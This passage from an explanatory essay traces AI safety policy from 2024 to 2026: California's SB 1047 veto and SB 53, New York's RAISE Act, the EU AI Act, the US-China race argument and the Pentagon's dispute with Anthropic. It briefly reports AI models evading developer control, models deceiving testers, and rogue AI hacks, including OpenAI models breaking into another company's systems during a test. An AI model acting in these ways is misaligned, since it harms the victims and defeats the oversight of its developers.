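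Eight Californian Democrats in the House, led by Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, called it "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed". Politico suggested that she opposed it because Senator Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi denied this. The American Prospect looked at the largest career donors to Lofgren and two colleagues, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, and found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors. The figure includes gifts from employees, many of whom presumably live in these members' districts, so it does not show that the money decided their position. Pelosi's household also owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

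Opponents warned that companies would leave California. But the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving its headquarters.

### One bill, opposite polls

Both sides had polls showing that voters agreed with them. The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a survey by the polling firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024) summarised it in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* as finding voters clearly against the bill. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that advocates regulation, had found a large majority in favour in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). After people criticised its polls, AIPI wrote another one with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*. Each poll questioned about 1,000 Californians online.

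| Poll (2024) | What people read before answering | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | Companies must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophic harm if they took too few precautions. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents fear red tape and departing companies. | 59% | 20% | 22% |
| Rosenblatt, 9–12 August | A new state agency would determine how AI models "can be developed". Small start-ups might pay tens of millions in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". Companies might leave and take jobs with them. | 28% | 46% | 26% |
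| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | Developers must have safety protocols and audits, under a new state board. Opponents fear harm to open-source AI and more concentrated power. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. | 62% | 25% | 13% |

The gap of more than 30 points in support comes mostly from how the questions were worded, since opinion could hardly have swung this far and back in two months. The question in the Chamber's poll did not mention safety tests or any danger they might prevent. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. A small start-up could not have owed the fines described, because the bill applied only to developers that spent over $100 million on one model. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill. Senator Wiener said the question described "a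 made-up bill no one is authoring".

Both AIPI questions included arguments from each side, with the supporters' case first in July and the opponents' case first in September, but support hardly differed between the two. That makes roughly 60 percent more believable than 28 percent, though many respondents were probably hearing of the bill for the first time.

Smaller changes of wording mattered too. In July, 74 percent supported requiring safety measures for advanced AI, but only 47 percent said their representatives should vote for the bill, and 38 percent were unsure. In September, after hearing which well-known people and groups were on each side, respondents sided with the supporters by only 48 to 33 percent. The opponents named included Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco. A signal like this from a trusted figure is called an elite cue. The question was also different in September,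 so the names may not explain the whole drop.

Rosenblatt also reported that voters preferred federal to state policy on AI by 51 to 25 percent. But when AIPI and Ball asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 percent preferred to leave it to the federal government. Legislators could therefore cite a poll in favor of either federal or state action. They also had little reason to fear losing votes over the bill, since 47 percent of voters told AIPI in July that a representative's support for it would not affect their vote.

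### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. It passed the Senate by 29 to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he had two main objections to the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, its strict standards did not depend on whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for important decisions, so they would apply to even the most basic uses of a large model.

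The objection about size had some merit. Under the bill, officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027 but not the $100 million minimum, so a cheap and dangerous model would have stayed outside the law. But that was a reason to widen the bill, and the veto left large models unregulated too. The objection about settings makes more sense for software that screens job applicants than for a model that might escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, because the danger from such a model comes from what it can do.

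### SB 53: disclosure without audits

Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest a better approach. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI companies likewise know more than anyone else about the risks of their own models, so the group wanted that knowledge to reach policymakers and outside experts.

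Senator Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had objected to the vetoed bill because it covered only large models, yet he signed one with the same computing threshold and an added revenue test. SB 53's lighter duties make his decision easier to defend, but his warning about a false sense of security applies to it at least as much as to the vetoed bill.

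A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

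The law does not set a safety standard for models, so a company could write a weak framework and comply with it. But the law does improve on the 2023 White House commitments. A company can no longer drop a promise quietly, because it must publish any important change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

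SB 53 had been stronger a few weeks earlier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what legislators removed "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would not have started until 2030. They also lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and raised the revenue threshold, which had been $100 million. Companies no longer have to publish risk assessments of models used only internally, but send the state confidential summaries instead. Several kinds of incident now count only if they kill or injure someone.

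Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late changes affecting employees. The new protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It excludes contractors and engineers on other teams who notice a danger, both of whom SB 1047 would have protected. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report something illegal, but a dangerous model may not break any law.

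### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047, since it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it is setting up an office to oversee developers. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry later spent heavily against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly.

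By October 2026 Illinois also had a law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states have faced federal attempts to override their laws.

The EU went further. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added rules for general-purpose models to its draft AI Act. The final act, passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold and low enough to include GPT-4. Officials can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or its number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to such models. These powers address Newsom's worry about small models better than either of California's bills did.

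Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can examine a model itself and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission cannot stop a training run in California, but few developers would willingly give up the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

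| Law and status | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum fine | Dropped on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Take reasonable care, pass audits, be able to shut down | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | New regulator, perjury, fines before any danger |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ calculations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | Audits, $10 million fine, cover for contractors |
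| RAISE Act, due to take effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ calculations; $500 million revenue | Much as SB 53, with reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | 10²⁵ calculations, or official designation | Test models and reduce systemic risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Risk duties for all foundation models |

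### Did lobbying empty the laws?

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, concludes that industry lobbying weakened SB 53, and the committee's explanation supports him. Most of the cuts were also ones a company would want, since they reduced outside checks, fines and the number of people who can safely complain. In his veto message, Newsom had demanded "severe consequences for bad actors", but a fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company with full duties under SB 53, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

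Still, the companies did not get everything they wanted. Several industry groups still opposed SB 53 or demanded further changes after the main cuts, while Anthropic supported it. Newsom's expert committee also had its own reasons for recommending transparency. It quotes the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, on an "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act. Compulsory disclosure is a sensible response. It does little harm if the danger is exaggerated, and if the danger is real it gives officials the evidence they need for stricter rules. It also avoids the problem Lofgren raised of punishing companies for failing tests that nobody has yet agreed on.

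This defence covers the decision not to set safety standards in 2025, but not the loss of the audits. The experts had discussed independent evaluation as well as disclosure, and Senator Scott Wiener's office summed up their approach as "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework without a settled science of AI safety. Without audits, the state depends largely on the company's account of itself and on the few employees whom the law protects. Lobbying seems the better explanation for the loss of the audits and the smaller fines, while real uncertainty explains much of the law's general design.

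If transparency was only a first step, legislators should be ready to go further when there is evidence to act on. The state's first anonymised summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) was still examining how California should implement the law. That summer, AI systems had carried out what Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, calls the first rogue AI hacks, which SB 53 did not cover. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting without any user's request as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Senator Wiener told Pho that the gap in SB 53 was a mistake.

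## 2025: from safety to the race with China

Joe Biden's administration worried about advanced AI but also wanted America to build it first. It began restricting exports of the best chips to China in October 2022, a year before Biden ordered frontier developers to report their safety tests. In October 2024 he signed a national security memorandum that called for the United States to lead the world in developing safe AI. Donald Trump kept the goal of leading the world in AI but dropped the emphasis on safety.

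Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, his executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever hindered the new policy. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Trump wanted AI systems free of "engineered social agendas", but his order did not mention catastrophic risk.

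On the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that reasoned roughly as well as OpenAI's best public one. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. The argument that slowing AI in the United States would hand the lead to China had become easier to believe.

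### Four summits, four names

The British government called the 2023 Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit. South Korea called the next one, in May 2024, the AI Seoul Summit, and gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety. But in Seoul, companies made their most specific promises yet on catastrophic risk. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company would choose its own levels, and nobody could punish a company for breaking its promises.

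France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying that his subject was AI opportunity and that safety had been the title of an earlier conference. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also repeated the charge of regulatory capture, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

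RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quotes Vance as adding that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". The dangers he described in Paris came from authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He did not discuss whether people might lose control of AI.

Business groups welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" after the safety focus of the British and Korean summits.

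The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's joint statement, while China signed it (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counted 61 signatory countries. The statement endorsed "inclusive and sustainable" AI and listed safety among other desirable qualities. The United States had reportedly objected to that wording, according to The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders' declaration* (2025). The British government gave a different reason, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the philosopher John Tasioulas attributed Britain's refusal partly to a wish to stay close to the United States.

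The statement contained no limits on AI, so the countries that refused to sign it did not block a safety agreement. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign because it considered the text too vague, and Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to advertise France as a place to invest in AI, so the US was not the only country that wanted to get ahead.

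In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes; others included science, jobs and wider access to computing power. More than 80 countries, this time including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the final declaration, which was voluntary. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. In just over two years, catastrophic risk had gone from the main subject of the summits to a minor item, while the number of signatories had roughly tripled.

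### New names for the safety institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at a security conference in Munich. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The same press release announced a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow, which is slightly awkward because the government also tests Anthropic's models.

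Loss of control remained a concern after the renaming. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI for defence, and warned that such systems have security weaknesses.

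The United States went further on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. CAISI would test models under voluntary agreements and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess Chinese and other rival systems and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

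MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission" under another name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and competition. Both have a point. The government kept its testers, which was not certain in early 2025. But "demonstrable" is a difficult standard to apply to loss of control, because fully demonstrating the risk would mean causing the disaster. An agency can demonstrate warning signs, such as a model that deceives its testers, if it decides that these count. The same office now also had to look for dangers in American models while defending American companies against foreign rules.

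### The plan to win

Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July under the heading "Winning the Race". They wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits, and that America had to win this race "just like we won the space race". They promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance, "all at once". In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, Ford (2025) described the aim as supremacy in the race with China. The introduction does not name China, but later parts of the plan make this aim fairly clear.

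The space race is a strange comparison. America won by landing on the Moon, and losing did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival. A race to superintelligence has no agreed finish line, and people who fear losing control of it think it could destroy the winner too.

The plan nevertheless includes several things safety researchers had been asking for. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems. It would have CAISI test whether frontier models could help people with weapons or cyberattacks. It also proposes that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and calls for enforcing this rather than relying on suppliers'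 word.

None of these measures would have slowed a frontier developer. The stated reason for the control research was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The research may be just as useful whatever the motive, but a government that wants to understand AI so that it can use more of it may not stop if the research goes badly.

### The race argument

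Most officials made the race argument without expressing any fear of AI itself. They said that AI will decide which countries are rich and strong, and that China is close behind. They argued that it matters who leads because authoritarian governments will use AI to spy on people and control what they read. They also said that American rules slow only American companies, because China is free to ignore them. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win AI. He put the American lead at about a year, according to *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026).

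People who do fear AI can make a stronger case for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay that many people in the industry read. He expected superintelligence soon and thought that it would be hard to control and that a dictatorship that had it might become impossible to overthrow. He argued that in a close race, neither side could stop to check its systems without falling behind, but a country with a comfortable lead could use some months of it for safety work at the critical moment. He therefore treated the danger as a reason for a careful country to get far ahead.

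This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the leading country using its lead for caution. Trump called a year's lead "a lot" but proposed using none of it that way. A country that is ahead may always think its lead is too small to slow down, especially if each new model seems to bring a decisive advantage closer. The argument also assumes that the extra time would be enough to solve the control problem, and a few months may not be.

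The simplest objection to racing China is that nobody wins if the system escapes control. Jon Wolfsthal, who handled arms control in Barack Obama's White House, wrote in support of a 2025 appeal against superintelligence that AI with general human abilities presents "a common challenge for all of humanity". An uncontrolled American system would be no better for Americans than an uncontrolled Chinese one. Racing makes sense only if the winner can probably control the system, or if the rival will build it anyway.

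Whether the rival will do so depends partly on what it expects. The table applies the invented example from the beginning to countries instead of companies. Each country gets 3 if both hold back. A country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of getting the 4. If there is a catastrophe, each gets −10 instead. The table shows average payoffs for the United States.

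| Risk if one races / if both race | Both hold back | Only US races | Only China races | Both race | Best choice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 2% | 3 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 1.8 | Race, whatever China does |
| 10% / 10% | 3 | 2.6 | −1.0 | 0.8 | Do whatever China does |
| 10% / 30% | 3 | 2.6 | −1.0 | −1.6 | Hold back, whatever China does |

If the risk is 2 percent, the race argument is right, given its own assumptions. At 10 percent, racing makes sense only if China races too. China faces the same payoffs, so the two countries can settle into either mutual restraint or a race, depending on what each believes about the other. Racing is partly self-fulfilling, because a president who announces a race for dominance gives Beijing a reason to speed up, and Chinese progress then seems to prove him right.

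In the last row, a second racer makes the danger much worse because both cut corners, and it would be better to let China race alone. Few politicians would accept this, and the example may be unfair to them because losing to China counts as zero, when many Americans would consider it a disaster. If a Chinese victory is worth −5 to the United States, holding back while China races yields −5.5 and joining the race yields about −3.4, so racing is again the better choice even with the 30 percent risk. But mutual restraint is still worth 3, more than the 2.6 from racing alone, so even somebody this afraid of China should want an agreement if the risk is 10 percent. Hawks and their critics therefore disagree mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and whether either side could check that the other was keeping its word.

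Verifying an agreement would be difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and the Action Plan proposed exploring the use of location features on such chips to catch smuggling into China. Inspectors could use similar features to check compliance with an agreement, but the plan mentions them only for enforcing export controls.

### What China said it wanted

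China's leaders publicly rejected the idea of an AI race and called for cooperation. On 26 July 2025, three days after the Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. At the Paris AI summit that February, China had promoted open-source AI as a way to spread the benefits worldwide, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025).

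These positions suited China, which had less access to advanced chips and could gain influence by giving its models away. Open release also does not make AI easier to control, since nobody can recall the copies. In 2017 the Chinese government had set itself the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Li did not offer to limit the training of Chinese frontier models.

The American government did little to find out how much of this was sincere. The Action Plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and it dismisses many existing efforts at AI governance as burdensome or vague. Yet the two countries had reached a small agreement as recently as November 2024, when Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but it shows that the subject was not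 too sensitive to discuss.

In 2025 Trump's administration showed no interest in a mutual deal. By the test set out at the beginning, this suggests that it wanted the lead for its own sake. It is less clear that it was exploiting the fear of extinction, since it mostly ignored that fear. Like the people giving the warnings, though, it believed that AI would be enormously powerful.

### Who or what is under threat

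*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how such beliefs turn into policy through a process called securitisation. Somebody with authority declares that a valued thing, such as a nation or the environment, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience rejects it, the declaration is only an attempt at securitisation. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, where people can argue about them.

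The 2023 extinction statement warned that AI threatened humanity, and its comparison of AI to nuclear war was bound to interest the military as well as safety regulators. Trump's officials warned instead that China threatened American power. The statement's signers and the officials wanted opposite responses to the same technology. Protecting humanity from AI calls for measures such as halting a training run, whereas countering a rival state calls for faster building, export controls and military use. Governments already have ministries, budgets and routines for countering rival states.

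Washington would probably have wanted to beat China at AI even if nobody had mentioned extinction. China's 2017 plan came first, and in 2021 an official American commission told Congress that the United States was unprepared to compete in AI. The theory that the warnings caused the race is more useful as a caution to campaigners, who can persuade a government that AI is a matter of survival but cannot control whether it thinks of humanity's survival or the nation's.

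### A call for prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which directly challenged the race. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, it proposed a remedy, but it did not specify who should enforce it or how to measure scientific agreement.

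More than 700 people had signed by the day of its launch, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later gave a figure of over 50,000. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as one would expect. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists a much less likely group alongside them:

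- Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck
- Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's highest-ranking military officer
- the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI
- Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

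The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the 2023 statement, but they did not sign this one, which would have ended their main project if carried out.

Russell said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures before proceeding. This was a generous reading, since the statement's first line asks for a prohibition, although drug companies work under a similar rule that is not usually called a ban. The institute also released a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated pace. Tegmark used the second figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because the other 95 percent may have included people who were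 undecided or wanted something else.

No government adopted the prohibition. Seven weeks after the launch, Trump signed an order declaring that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and needed to free its companies from state regulation.

### The fight over state laws

That order followed two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws, which is called preemption. There is a reasonable case for preemption, because fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for a small company, and AI models are used across state borders. But in 2025 Congress had no national safety standard to replace the state laws.

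In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's "big, beautiful" budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the ban as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Sacks and Kratsios supported it. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote it as a funding condition to fit the Senate's rules for budget bills. States would have to refrain from regulating AI for ten years to get a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording put the whole $42 billion broadband programme at risk.

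The opposition crossed party lines. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, lists opponents including 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, agreed on a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports that by the end of the next day she was leading the effort to remove the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July.

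Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz voted to remove his own proposal once it was clear that he had lost. The Republican rebels talked about deepfakes (realistic fake videos), jobs and states' rights rather than extinction, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, came closest to the worry about extinction when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. She also admitted that she had voted for the bill without noticing the ban. In the language of securitisation, the audience rejected the White House's claim that winning the race required an exceptional measure.

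Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Trump then acted alone, signing the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December. It ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from such states unless they agreed not to enforce the laws. The Action Plan had still said in July that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws.

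Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws. He told them to spare state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but he made no such exception for catastrophic risk. His main example of a bad law was a Colorado measure against discrimination by algorithms, but the order's provisions on disclosure matter more for frontier developers. The order required the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would replace the states' own. California's SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so the order put one of the country's few laws on catastrophic AI risk in doubt.

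The order left state laws in force, because a president cannot cancel them by order. The task force would have to persuade judges that each law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution. In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the firm Latham & Watkins, expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain. Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act later that month.

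## January to August 2026: security powers and the first serious incidents

In December 2025 the Trump administration was trying to free American AI companies from state rules. Within six months it had twice used national security powers against one of them, Anthropic. It labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain in March, and in June ordered it to cut off every foreign user of its best models. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. Officials no longer treated AI risk as hypothetical, although most of the dangers they acted on were not the ones in the extinction statement.

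### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision.

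The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on killing without human supervision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services. He thought no supplier should have a veto over the military.

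Both positions were reasonable. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they can't remove Amodei. However, "lawful" is a weak limit if the law is older than the technology. The restrictions also relied on the Pentagon to comply, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor enforce the terms technically.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Biden had used the same law in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests.

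Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

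### One company, two courts

The formal letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded the company from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through contractors. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
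|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which grew out of a 2010 provision on sabotage of military systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| First decision | 26 March: blocks the government's measures during the case | 8 April: refuses to suspend the label |
| Main decision | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

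In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials had finished after Trump's and Hegseth's posts. In it, officials warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach or alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's "black box", and argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been so hostile in the press.

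Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and that it had not given the company a fair hearing first. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to buy its AI from other companies.

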